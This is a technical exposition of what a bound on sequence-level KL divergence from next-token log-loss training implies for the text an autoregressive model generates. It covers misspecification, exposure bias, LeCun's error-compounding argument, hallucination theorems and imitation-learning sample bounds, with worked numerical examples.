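# Log-loss training of autoregressive models under misspecification: what a bound on sequence-level KL does and does not imply for deployed behaviour

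## Next-token log-loss and the distribution over whole sequences

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters so that it gives high probability to whatever came next at each point in a large body of recorded text. To write, the model draws the next piece of text from its probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. After the first draw, it is continuing text that is partly its own, whereas in training every prefix came from the record. If a model predicts each next piece of recorded text well, what does that imply about the text it writes itself?

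The training loss already measures a distance between two distributions over entire texts, the record's and the model's. This distance can still be large when every prediction looks good. Both facts follow from a few lines of algebra.

A model predicts tokens, which are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, illustrate byte-pair encoding, the usual way of making tokens, with the string "abcababc". The most frequent neighbouring pair is "ab", and replacing it with a new symbol, d, gives "dcddc". The most frequent pair is then "dc", and replacing it with e gives "ede". On English text, the procedure produces a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens.

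### From one token to the whole sequence

Write x for a sequence of H tokens, xₜ for the token at position t, and sₜ for the prefix, meaning all the tokens before position t. A conditional distribution P(xₜ | sₜ) gives the probability of each possible token at position t once the prefix is known. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of these conditionals:

P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | s₂) · … · P(x_H | s_H)

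This autoregressive factorisation holds for any distribution over sequences. The model's distribution Q factorises the same way, into the model's next-token probabilities.

Log-loss is the sum, over the tokens in a sequence, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token when predicting it. A token given probability one half adds 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a token given probability one adds nothing. Since a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, the log-loss on a sequence x is −log Q(x), where Q(x) is the probability the model gives the whole sequence.

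Now average over sequences drawn from the data's distribution P, writing E_P for that average, and add and subtract log P(x):

E_P[−log Q(x)] = E_P[−log P(x)] + E_P[log (P(x) / Q(x))]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that would remain even with a perfect model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q), which is never negative and is zero only when P and Q are the same. Because the entropy does not depend on the model, a parameter setting minimises the log-loss if and only if it minimises the KL (*Unraveling Syntax*, 2025).

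One more step splits the KL by position. The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is a product of ratios, one per token, so its logarithm is a sum. The term for position t depends only on the tokens up to t. Average it over xₜ first, holding the prefix fixed, and the result is the KL between the two next-token distributions at that prefix. Then average over prefixes:

KL(P‖Q) = the sum over t of E_P[ KL( P(· | sₜ) ‖ Q(· | sₜ) ) ]

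This is the chain rule for KL. Its prefixes come from P, so training on this objective requires only samples of the data, not samples from the model. Baptista and colleagues give this as one reason for choosing KL in this direction. No term is negative, so if the total is small, the average error at every position is small too.

P is the distribution of the training data after the developers have filtered it, removed duplicates and reweighted sources. Baptista and colleagues point out that this processing shifts the distribution and breaks the usual assumption of independent samples. A model close to P is therefore close to the processed data rather than to human writing at large.

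### A two-token example

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and every sequence has length two. In the data, the first token is A with probability 0.9, and the second is A with probability 0.8 if the first was A and 0.5 if it was B. The model assigns probability 0.8 to A as the first token. For the second token, it matches the data after A but assigns probability 0.9 to A after B.

| Sequence | P (data) | Q (model) |
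|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| AB | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| BA | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| BB | 0.05 | 0.02 |

At the first position, the KL is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.2), or 0.037 nats. At the second, it is zero after A and 0.511 nats after B. B is the first token in a tenth of the data's sequences, so the second position contributes 0.051 nats, and the total is 0.088 nats. Computing the KL directly from the four rows of the table gives the same total, as does subtracting the entropy of the data (0.845 nats) from the model's expected log-loss (0.933 nats).

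The model's own text begins with B one time in five, against one in ten in the record, so its worst prediction comes up twice as often as it did in the training average. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes next-token training as "seemingly" ignoring this feedback loop. "Seemingly" is the right word, because the surplus of B's is a prediction error that the loss already includes, as 0.037 nats at the first position. If the KL over whole sequences is zero, the model's rollouts (sequences it produces by acting on its own earlier outputs) have exactly the distribution of the data, whatever the source of the prefixes during training.

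However, the log-loss limits how often the model generates a prefix that never occurs in the data, but not how the model continues it, because such a prefix has zero weight in the sum.

### The same objective in robotics

People who train robots and self-driving cars faced this question before language modellers did. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes behaviour cloning as a way to reduce learning to act to ordinary supervised prediction, by fitting a model that predicts a demonstrator's actions from recorded observations. The old worry is that a car drifts slightly from the demonstrator's path, reaches a position that no recording covers, makes worse errors there, and drifts further.

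Rohatgi and colleagues treat next-token prediction as behaviour cloning. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the environment appends that token to the text. Next-token prediction with log-loss is then a special case of behaviour cloning in which the environment is deterministic, so theorems about behaviour cloning apply to language models. The language literature calls the drift error amplification or exposure bias. The chain rule also holds when the environment is random. Given the same state and action, the environment's response has the same probabilities under the demonstrator and the learner, so those factors cancel in the ratio and only the differences between action probabilities remain.

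### Two other distances

Training minimises KL, but KL is awkward to interpret because it has no upper limit and becomes infinite if the model gives probability zero to anything the data contain. Theorists therefore often state their results in one of two bounded distances.

Total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. In the example, the probabilities differ most on the sequence BA, which has probability 0.05 in the data and 0.18 in the model, so TV is 0.13. An event can be anything you can check in a text, such as "the program compiles" or "the reply contains a slur", so TV is the easiest of the three to connect to behaviour.

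Squared Hellinger distance, written Hel² below, is the sum over sequences of (√P(x) − √Q(x))². It ranges from 0 to 2, and in the example it is 0.050. Some papers, including *Robust hypothesis testing and distribution estimation in Hellinger distance* (2020), multiply this sum by one half, so their values are half as large as the ones here.

Three inequalities tie the distances together:

TV² ≤ Hel² ≤ 2 · TV

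Hel² ≤ KL

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

*Robust hypothesis testing* proves the first line in a few steps. For any two probabilities p and q, (√p − √q)² is at most |√p − √q| · (√p + √q), which equals |p − q|; summing over sequences gives the right-hand side. The left-hand side follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to the same product. The second line appears as a lemma in *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning* (2023). The third is Pinsker's inequality, and in the example it allows a TV of up to 0.21 where the true value is 0.13. (Papers that measure KL in bits carry an extra factor of log 2 under the root.)

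A small TV or squared Hellinger distance does not imply a small KL. Suppose a model matches the data distribution except that it gives zero probability to one sequence, which has probability one in a million in the data. TV and squared Hellinger are then both about one in a million, but KL is infinite.

KL adds exactly along a sequence, but for squared Hellinger, *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) proves only an approximate chain rule, an inequality. In the two-token example, the conditional squared Hellinger distances, averaged over the data's prefixes, come to 0.041, while the distance between the full distributions is 0.050. The mismatch can be far larger over long sequences. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) quotes bounds that allow the per-position sum to lie anywhere between a seventh of the whole-sequence value and roughly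 H times it. Much of the disagreement about whether errors grow with length depends on this looseness.

### When no model in the class fits

Whether the KL can go to zero depends on the model class, the set of all distributions that a given architecture can represent as its parameters vary. The class is well-specified if it contains P (Foster and colleagues use the term "realizable") and misspecified if it does not. Under misspecification, even the best model in the class has some error. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) splits a trained model's KL into the smallest KL that any model in the class achieves and the excess over that minimum. More data and better optimisation can shrink only the excess.

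Rohatgi and colleagues name several ways in which a class can be misspecified. The obvious one is limited capacity, since a model of finite size has to represent something as complicated as all the text on the internet. Bigger models may solve this problem for much of the text, but some conditionals are hard for any efficient program. In *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) discuss text in which a number is followed by its prime factors. Such text is easy to write by choosing the primes first, multiplying them, and putting the product in front, but predicting it from left to right requires factoring the number. Given the product, the true conditional gives probability one to the correct digit at each remaining position. A predictor that cannot factor has to spread its probability, so its log-loss stays above the entropy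 of the data however long it trains.

Arnon and colleagues turn this into a general criterion, based on the gap between how uncertain the next token can appear to an efficient predictor, summed over positions, and the true entropy of the string. An efficient left-to-right generator with small KL exists exactly when this gap is small. The generator's designer may use full knowledge of P, so a large gap is not caused by a shortage of data. The result assumes that problems such as factoring are hard, and that the generator retains little or nothing between steps except the text itself. A generator with enough private memory could choose the primes first and store them.

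A model may also have less information than the demonstrator had. Rohatgi and colleagues give the case of a demonstrator whose actions depend on the full history and a learner that conditions only on the current state. The counterpart in text is a document longer than the context window, the stretch of tokens that a model can read at once. Suppose a sequence has three tokens, where the first is a fair coin flip, the second is a comma, and the third repeats the first. A model that reads only the previous token can do no better at the third position than to give each outcome probability one half. Its sequence-level KL is then log 2, about 0.69 nats, all from the third position, and half of the sequences it generates have a third token that doesn't match the first. Here the missing fact is in the record, which is a different problem from a fact that influenced the demonstrator but was never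 recorded.

The remaining case is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. P is then the large model's distribution, and the small model may have no parameter setting that reproduces it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Coverage Principle* that KL is in general impossible to estimate, because nobody knows the probability that the data's distribution gives to a text. In distillation, the large model can supply that probability.

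### What a per-token loss hides

For ordinary text, developers can measure the log-loss but not how it splits into entropy and KL. A loss of 2 nats per token might be 1.999 nats of entropy and 0.001 of KL, or 1.9 of entropy and 0.1 of KL. Comparing two models on the same data is easier, because the unknown entropy cancels and the difference in loss equals the difference in KL.

Developers also usually report the loss as an average over positions, which is how *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) defines it. By the chain rule, the KL over whole sequences is the average excess loss per token multiplied by the length H. An excess of 0.001 nats per token is therefore 0.1 nats over 100 tokens and 10 nats over 10,000. At 100 tokens the model's distribution is close to the data's, but at 10,000 the KL no longer gives any useful limit on the distance between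 them.

Sequence-level KL can also grow with length in good models. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task at three sequence lengths and found that the KL at the end of training rose in proportion to the length. They also prove that this can happen in a one-parameter model class that contains the true distribution. For any method of picking a model from n training sequences of length H, some distribution in the class leads to a KL of at least H/(4n) with probability at least one quarter. More data lower this bound, whereas misspecification can leave a per-token error that no amount of data removes. *VeriCache* (2026) considers a model running on a compressed version of its working memory and notes that if the average KL at every position is at least ε, the KL over the whole output is at least ε times the output's length.

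## What a given sequence-level KL says about a model's outputs

Suppose you know that a model's sequence-level KL is at most ε nats. If you draw prompts from the training distribution and sample every token from the model's own probabilities, you can turn ε into limits on what the model writes. (New prompts and other decoding rules void these limits, as a later section explains, and how large ε is for real models is a question for measurement.)

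### Events that the data never contain

Call the set of all sequences with positive probability in the data the support of P, and write Q(support) for the probability that the model's output falls inside it. Then

−KL(P‖Q) = E_P[log (Q(x) / P(x))] ≤ log E_P[Q(x) / P(x)] = log Q(support)

The middle step uses Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. In the last step the factors P(x) cancel, leaving the sum of Q(x) over the support. So the model generates a sequence in the support with probability at least exp(−ε), and the probability that it generates one the data never contain is at most 1 − exp(−ε).

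The limit is about 1% at ε = 0.01 and 63% at ε = 1. At ε = 100 it is only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ below 1, so it has no practical effect. The limit applies to the combined probability of all events absent from the data. If the data contain neither slurs nor working malware and ε is 0.01, the probability that an output contains either is at most 1%.

"Never" has to mean probability zero under P, which nobody can confirm from a finite sample. An event absent from a million independent sequences could still have a probability of about three in a million.

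The limit is also only an upper bound, so a large KL removes the guarantee without showing that anything is wrong with the text. Suppose the demonstrator chooses between "big" and "large" with equal probability, while the model picks "big" nine times in ten. Each such choice adds 0.51 nats, so a text with twenty of them has a KL of about 10 nats. At that KL, the bound allows the model to leave the demonstrator's support almost always, even though this model never does.

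### Events that the data sometimes contain

For an event with probability p in the data and q in the model, sort all sequences into those where the event happens and those where it does not. Merging outcomes like this cannot increase the KL, so

p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ ε

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses this reduction to two outcomes to prove both of the general inequalities that appear further down. Solving for q gives the range of probabilities that the model may assign to the event:

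| Probability in the data | Range in the model if ε = 0.01 | Range in the model if ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1.0% | 0 to 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.0000017% to 1.4% | practically 0 to 64% |
| 10% | 6.3% to 14.8% | 0.0002% to 76% |
| 50% | 43% to 57% | 3.5% to 96.5% |

A model can reach either end of each range by copying the data and changing only how often the event happens.

The second row shows where the guarantee is weak. Suppose that in one text in a thousand, the author admits to not knowing something. With ε = 0.01, the model can write such a text as rarely as once in 60 million. At that rate, a million outputs would most likely contain no admissions, whereas a model that matched the data would be expected to produce a thousand. A tenfold reduction, from 0.1% to 0.01%, requires a KL of only 0.0014 nats.

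The event can grow about fourteenfold but shrink sixty-thousandfold because the first logarithm is weighted by p. Training averages the loss over the data, so the loss on a behaviour that makes up a thousandth of the data is multiplied by a thousandth. When the model moves probability onto the rare event, it takes that probability from everything else, and the resulting loss has weight 1 − p, which is close to one. A small KL is therefore fairly good evidence that a model has not acquired a common new behaviour, but poor evidence that it has kept a rare one. The absence of a rare behaviour may matter a great deal if that behaviour is a warning or a refusal.

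A small ε also allows a large KL on rare kinds of prompt. When training and use share one distribution of prompts, ε is the KL between the data's and the model's distributions of replies, averaged over prompts. A kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of the total can have a KL of 10 nats while the average stays at 0.01 nats. The guarantee then holds on average across users but not for those who send that kind of prompt.

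### Any bounded payoff

A payoff is any function that gives each text a number between 0 and R, such as a grade or the fraction of tests a program passes. The average payoff under the data and the average under the model differ by at most R times the total variation distance, so a bound on that distance limits the difference for every such payoff.

Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), supplies one bound. Xu and colleagues use it in this way to carry their KL results over to rewards on whole rollouts. Once the KL reaches 2 nats it is useless, because the right-hand side reaches 1, and no total variation distance exceeds 1. An inequality of Bretagnolle and Huber, which *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) states in full, stays below 1 for every finite KL:

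TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL))

*On f-Divergences* (2018) reports that Pinsker's bound is tighter up to a KL of 1.594 nats, and Bretagnolle and Huber's is tighter beyond that. At ε = 3, Bretagnolle and Huber's bound is 0.975, which is valid but gives very little information.

On a 100-point scale with ε = 0.01, Pinsker's inequality implies that the two averages differ by at most 7.1 points. This bound is nearly tight, since the table's last row shows that an event's probability can change by 7.0 percentage points. The bound scales with the square root of the KL, so halving the bound requires a KL four times smaller.

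The bound is much tighter if every text in the data earns full marks. The model's texts then earn full marks with probability at least exp(−0.01), so the model's average is at least 99.0 points. The bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to ε instead of its square root.

The payoff must have a ceiling. At ε = 0.01, an action absent from the data can have a probability of 1%. If that action does $1 million of damage, the expected loss is $10,000. If the payoff adds one point per token, R equals the length H, so the bound grows with length even if ε stays fixed.

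### Why a loss on recorded prefixes limits rollouts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) list exposure bias among the causes that others have suggested for false statements. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes how, after one error, the model conditions every later token on a corrupted prefix. How can an average over clean prefixes limit what the model does after an error?

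A bound of ε on the sequence-level KL limits how often a rollout leaves the support of the data distribution P. Every rollout starts on a prefix that occurs in the data, and the training loss covers the model's predictions as long as the rollout stays on such prefixes. If the model gives total probability u at one of these prefixes to tokens that never follow it in the data, the KL at that prefix is at least −log(1 − u), which increases with u. A rollout that leaves the support cannot return, because every text that begins with an impossible prefix is itself impossible under P. The probability of leaving at some point is therefore the probability that the finished text is outside the support, which is at most 1 − exp(−ε).

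What a model writes after an exit does not affect the KL. Suppose two models match the data exactly, except that each opens one text in a hundred with a token that no recorded text begins with. After that token, one model writes a sensible paragraph and the other writes abuse. Both have a KL of 0.01 nats. The payoff bounds hold for both because they assume that an exit lowers the payoff by the whole range R.

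The older theory of imitation learning makes the same pessimistic assumption. As Foster and colleagues recount, a learner that picks the wrong action at a rate of L per step on the demonstrator's states loses at most about R · H · L in its own rollouts. H · L is roughly the chance of a slip somewhere in H steps, and R is the reward lost if the slip ruins everything after it. If each step is worth one point, R equals H and the bound grows with the square of the length. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the loss can be this large even in a problem with only three states.

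Many mistakes do less damage. Foster and colleagues measure this with a recoverability parameter, the most damage one wrong action can do if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. For example, a driver who drifts towards the kerb can usually steer back. But after deployment the learner, not the demonstrator, has to correct the mistake, and recordings of someone who never drifts contain no examples of steering back. On-policy training supplies such examples by asking the demonstrator what to do in states the learner has reached.

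### LeCun's argument that long answers must fail

Yann LeCun, a deep-learning researcher then at New York University and Meta, drew a much stronger conclusion from the same picture in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard (LeCun, 2024). He let e be the probability that any one token takes the output outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls exponentially with n, and he called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)" on his slide. If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time. The probability of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens if e is 1%, and about every 700 if it is 0.1% (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*).

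For a demonstrator who always gives the same answer to a prompt, this is the KL bound with an equals sign. P puts probability one on a single sequence, so the KL is minus the logarithm of the model's probability for that sequence. Write eₜ for the model's probability of a wrong token at position t when everything before it is right. Then

P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − e_H) = exp(−KL(P‖Q))

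If every eₜ equals e, the product is (1 − e)^H. LeCun's formula therefore agrees with the theorems on sequence-level KL, and a KL that grows linearly with length is equivalent to an accuracy that decays exponentially.

The product above does not require errors to be independent, because each eₜ is already conditional on a correct prefix. Even so, LeCun calls the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, and his slide of September 2025 states the assumption next to the formula, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Miranda also lists it, along with a constant e and errors that cannot be repaired. It remains in dispute how eₜ changes along the text and whether one wrong token spoils the answer.

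Accuracy on long answers depends heavily on whether e is constant. If eₜ were 1% at the first token and fell as 1/t², an answer of any length would be right more than 98% of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in a minority of key tokens, and replaces the formula with one that has separate error rates for key tokens and the rest. It cites a finding that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. This is a plausible account of where errors occur, but if 9% of tokens are key tokens at every length, accuracy still decays exponentially, with a smaller e averaged over all the tokens. The decay stops being exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text.

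*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) instead models a failure probability that rises with the errors already in the context, growing by a factor of 1 + c at each step. With a starting rate of 0.1% and c = 0.01, it reaches 0.27% at step 100 and 2% at step 300. The paper fits neither the starting rate nor c, and offers the formula as a qualitative picture. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) provides some older evidence for the effect. Its models predicted the last digit of an answer more accurately and more confidently when given the correct earlier digits. Both observations concern what follows a first mistake. They imply that mistakes cluster, but they do not change the share of answers with no mistakes, which depends only on the error rates after correct prefixes.

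Much therefore depends on whether a model can repair its errors. Under plain sampling, it cannot delete a token, but it can write that the last line was wrong and redo it. *Beyond Exponential Decay* calls such self-correction routine, whereas *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) agrees with LeCun that a model cannot roll back an early error, which may spread through the rest of its reasoning. Miranda proposes testing a two-state model, in which a text is either on track or off track and has some probability of getting back on track. If a text goes off track with probability 1% per step and returns with probability 10%, the probability that it is on track at any late step is about 91%, however long the text is. Miranda has in mind systems that go beyond plain sampling by adding a verifier, such as a proof checker that rejects an invalid step so that the model can try again.

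Repair helps only if success means a correct final result. If every token must be right, as in copying out a key, a later correction doesn't help and the product formula still applies. If the data contain people making mistakes and fixing them, a mistake followed by a fix is in the support, and log-loss trains the model to produce both. If the demonstrator never makes mistakes, the data contain no repairs, and any ability to recover has to generalise from something else.

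A commenter in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes the related objection that text can leave the training distribution and still be coherent and true. The KL bound is exact for one fixed answer, but most questions have many acceptable answers, some of which may never occur in the data.

### Fidelity to the data and truth

All of these limits compare the model with its data. If 5% of the documents in the data contain a falsehood, 5% of the documents written by a model with a KL of zero will too. Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, for one kind of fact, clean data does not solve this problem.

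These facts are arbitrary, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, and can't be worked out from other documents. If a fifth of the training documents state a fact that appears nowhere else in the training set, then by the Good-Turing estimate, about a fifth of new documents will state facts that the training set lacks. A model whose probabilities match this rate must produce statements absent from the training set about a fifth of the time. Nearly all of those statements will be false, because the training data gives no way to separate the true ones from the false, and far more false ones are possible.

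The theorem makes this exact under strong simplifying conditions. The training documents are independent draws from a fixed distribution, each contains at most one arbitrary statement, and every statement in them is true. There are no prompts. False statements far outnumber true ones, and given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have equal expected probability. Then for any learning algorithm and n documents, with probability at least 99%,

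rate of falsehoods ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Miscalibration is the total variation distance between the model's distribution and one that gives each statement the average probability, in the data, of the statements that the model produces with similar probability. It is zero if these averages match the model's own probabilities. With a million documents, a fifth of the facts seen once, 100,000 falsehoods per fact and a miscalibration of 0.02, the bound is 17%.

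This result is consistent with the limit of 1 − exp(−ε) on how often a model states falsehoods when the data contain none. A model that states falsehoods 17% of the time on such data must have a KL of at least −log 0.83, or about 0.19 nats. For a calibrated model, arbitrary facts therefore set a minimum ε that only more data can lower. A model could avoid every falsehood by repeating only facts from its training set, but it would give probability zero to every true statement it had not seen. Its KL would then be infinite, so log-loss penalizes it far more than a model that guesses.

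The theorem doesn't cover facts that appear many times, such as the titles of published articles, or facts that follow from a rule, such as sums. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get those wrong, so invented citations need another explanation, perhaps limited capacity. They also argue that generating text one token at a time is not a statistical cause of errors, because a document's log-loss is the sum of its token losses, though they say limits on computation may make a difference.

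The 2025 sequel replaces the story about unseen facts with a more general one about classification. Kalai and colleagues divide plausible strings into valid ones and errors, and build a test set with half its strings drawn from the (error-free) data and half drawn uniformly from the errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test: accept a string if the model's probability for it exceeds one divided by the number of possible errors. Then

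rate of errors ≥ 2 · misclassification rate − (valid strings / possible errors) − calibration gap

The calibration gap is the difference between the data's and the model's probability of an accepted string. The proof starts from twice the misclassification rate, which equals the data's probability of a rejected string plus the share of errors that the classifier accepts. Each accepted error has a model probability above the threshold, so that share is at most the model's probability of producing an accepted error. The data's probability of a rejected string differs from the model's only by the calibration gap. The model's probability of a rejected string comes from rejected errors and from valid strings too improbable to contribute much.

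The calibration gap should be small after training if the model class is rich enough to allow one adjustment: multiplying the model's probability for every accepted string by a factor s and renormalising. At s = 1, the slope of the log-loss with respect to s has the same magnitude as the gap, so if the gap is not zero, a small change in s lowers the loss. The class need not contain the data's distribution.

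A misspecified class can cause errors by itself, as in the earlier example of the coin flip and the comma. Kalai and colleagues give an English example with models that predict each word from the previous two. Such a model cannot tell "She lost it and was completely out of" (her mind) from "He lost it and was completely out of" (his mind), so it errs at least half the time. The smallest possible KL is again log 2, so the limit for absent events is 1 − exp(−log 2) = 1/2, which is exactly the minimum error rate.

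The sequel adds prompts and counts "I don't know" as a valid reply. For arbitrary facts, the error rate is still at least the share of training examples whose prompt appears exactly once with a real answer, minus the calibration gap and terms that are small when the training set is large and there are many possible wrong answers. An algorithm with perfect calibration nearly achieves this rate, so the bound cannot be improved much.

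Kalai and colleagues restrict the conclusion to base models. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it is badly calibrated. Later training could push a language model the same way. They argue that the usual tests discourage this, because nine of the ten benchmarks they examined grade answers as simply right or wrong, so a guess can gain a point and "I don't know" never does. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t.

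## Theorems for model classes that contain the true distribution

A small distance between the model's distribution and that of its data limits what the model writes. Theorists long believed that the number of training sequences needed to achieve this small distance grew steeply with sequence length. For model classes that contain the demonstrator's distribution, a 2024 theorem bounds that number almost independently of length.

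### Why a small error was thought to cost H²

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved the older bound from the previous section in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. When each step is worth up to one point, the bound is H² · L points, where L is again the learner's error rate per step on the demonstrator's states.

*Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) outlines the proof, which splits each rollout at the first mistake. The learner loses nothing before that mistake and is assumed to lose one point at every remaining step.

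Some problems are this bad. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote the result of the 2010 example, in which the learner's cost is (1 − HL) times the demonstrator's cost, plus H²L. Three states are enough to produce this formula. From the start, one action leads permanently to a good state, where every step earns a point, and the other leads permanently to a bad state, where no step does. The demonstrator always chooses the good state, and the learner errs only at the start, with probability H · L. Since the start is one step out of H, the learner's average error rate per step is L.

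With H = 100 and L = 0.1%, the learner takes the wrong turn in 10% of rollouts and loses 100 points each time, so its average loss is 10 points per rollout. On the demonstrator's own sequences, it makes only 0.1 mistakes per sequence on average. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) uses the same layout to show that the quadratic dependence is also tight when later payoffs are discounted instead of cut off at step H.

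Ross and colleagues also cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen that is closer to text. Its formula fits a learner that should copy the previous symbol of a binary sequence but flips it with a small probability. After a flip, the learner copies the wrong symbol until it flips again. With a flip probability of 0.1%, a rollout of 100 symbols contains about 4.7 wrong ones on average. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe a self-driving car with the same problem. In the recordings, the car's previous action predicts its next one almost perfectly, so once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking.

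### DAgger and recoverability

Ross and colleagues proposed the algorithm DAgger (dataset aggregation) in response. It starts with behaviour cloning on the demonstrator's recordings. The learner then acts, and the demonstrator labels each state the learner reaches with the action the demonstrator would have taken there. The algorithm adds these labelled states to the earlier data, trains a new learner on all of it, and repeats. For text, the demonstrator would have to supply the next token after prefixes that the model wrote.

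The guarantee depends on the recoverability parameter from the previous section, written μ here. L now denotes the error rate on the learner's own states. Suppose the learner acts for t steps and the demonstrator finishes the sequence. Letting the learner act for one more step lowers performance by at most μ times the probability that it errs at that step. Increasing t from 0 to H therefore lowers performance by at most μ · H · L in total.

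If L is 0.1% and H is 100, the loss is at most 0.1 points when μ is 1 but at most 10 points when μ is 100, which is no better than the bound for behaviour cloning. The three-state problem has μ = 100 because even the demonstrator can't leave the bad state.

Ross and colleagues show that, under conditions on the loss function, about μH rounds of DAgger (up to logarithmic factors) produce at least one learner with a loss of about μHL plus a constant, where L is the error of the best model in the class on the pooled states. The class need not contain the demonstrator, but it must contain a model that predicts the demonstrator well across the states that successive learners visited.

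### Counting errors by whole sequence

The bound of H² · L takes the error rate L as given, so a guarantee in terms of data also requires a bound on L after training on n sequences. Suppose the demonstrator belongs to a finite class Π of |Π| candidate models, and let δ be the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. Foster and colleagues recount that L is then at most about log(|Π|/δ)/n. Longer sequences don't improve this bound, because the steps within a sequence depend on one another and may carry little more information than a single step. If the total payoff has range R, the learner then loses at most about R · H · log(|Π|/δ)/n.

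Both parts of this argument are tight, but in different problems, and no single model can make both tight at once. The error rate L is largest when a wrong model errs at every step of a few sequences, while the loss reaches R · H · L when the model errs at only one step of each sequence it gets wrong.

For deterministic models, counting sequences instead of steps removes the extra H. Suppose a candidate disagrees with the demonstrator at least once on a share p of sequences. It matches all n training sequences with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−np). If p exceeds log(|Π|/δ)/n, this probability is below δ/|Π|. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate with p above this threshold disagrees with the demonstrator on some training sequence, and any candidate that matches all the training sequences loses at most R · log(|Π|/δ)/n.

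This argument works even if the training loss only counts wrong actions. Language models assign probabilities to many possible tokens, so they rarely match or fail outright. Extending the argument to them requires a loss that uses those probabilities.

### The theorem for log-loss

Foster and colleagues prove that, if Π contains the demonstrator, the model with the lowest log-loss on n independent sequences satisfies

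Hel²(P, Q) ≤ 2 · log(|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here P and Q are distributions over whole sequences, and H does not appear. The demonstrator may be deterministic or stochastic.

The proof begins with the fact that minimising log-loss is the same as maximum likelihood, which means choosing the candidate that gives the recorded sequences the highest probability.

Now fix one wrong candidate Q and ask how likely it is to beat the truth. On each sequence, take the square root of the likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x) and average it over the data:

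E_P[√(Q(x) / P(x))] = the sum over x of √(P(x) · Q(x)) = 1 − Hel²(P, Q)/2

Without the square root, the average would be 1 for any Q with the same support as P, however different the two distributions are. Because the n sequences are independent, the product of the n square roots has average (1 − Hel²/2)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−n · Hel²/2).

Training can select Q over P only if the product is at least 1. The product is non-negative, so by Markov's inequality the probability of this is at most the product's average. Training therefore selects Q over P with probability at most exp(−n · Hel²/2).

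If Q's squared Hellinger distance exceeds 2 · log(|Π|/δ)/n, this probability is below δ/|Π|. There are at most |Π| such candidates, so by a union bound (adding up their probabilities), the probability that any of them is selected is below δ, which completes the proof.

Sequence length does not appear in the bound because each whole sequence counts as one observation. Extra tokens can increase the distance between two distributions, but they also make the distributions easier to distinguish, and the same quantity measures both effects.

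The theorem does not contradict Chen and colleagues' lower bound of H/(4n) on the KL, because a small squared Hellinger distance does not imply a small KL.

For a deterministic demonstrator, Foster and colleagues turn the distance into a limit on payoff:

loss in payoff ≤ 4R · Hel²(P, Q)

The proof uses the probability that the demonstrator and the learner choose differently at least once in a sequence. This probability is the same whichever of them is in control while the other only states its choices, because the probability that both follow a given sequence at every step is the same in either case. An error on the demonstrator's sequences therefore carries over to the learner's rollouts without an extra factor of H.

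Suppose a text demonstrator always gives the same reply to a prompt, and the model assigns that reply probability q. The loss is at most R · (1 − q), and Hel² is 2 − 2√q, which is at least 1 − q.

### A case with numbers

With a million candidate models, 10,000 training sequences and δ = 1%, log(|Π|/δ) is 18.4 and the squared Hellinger distance is at most 0.0037. Since TV² ≤ Hel², the probability of any event under the model differs from its probability under the data distribution by at most 6.1 percentage points.

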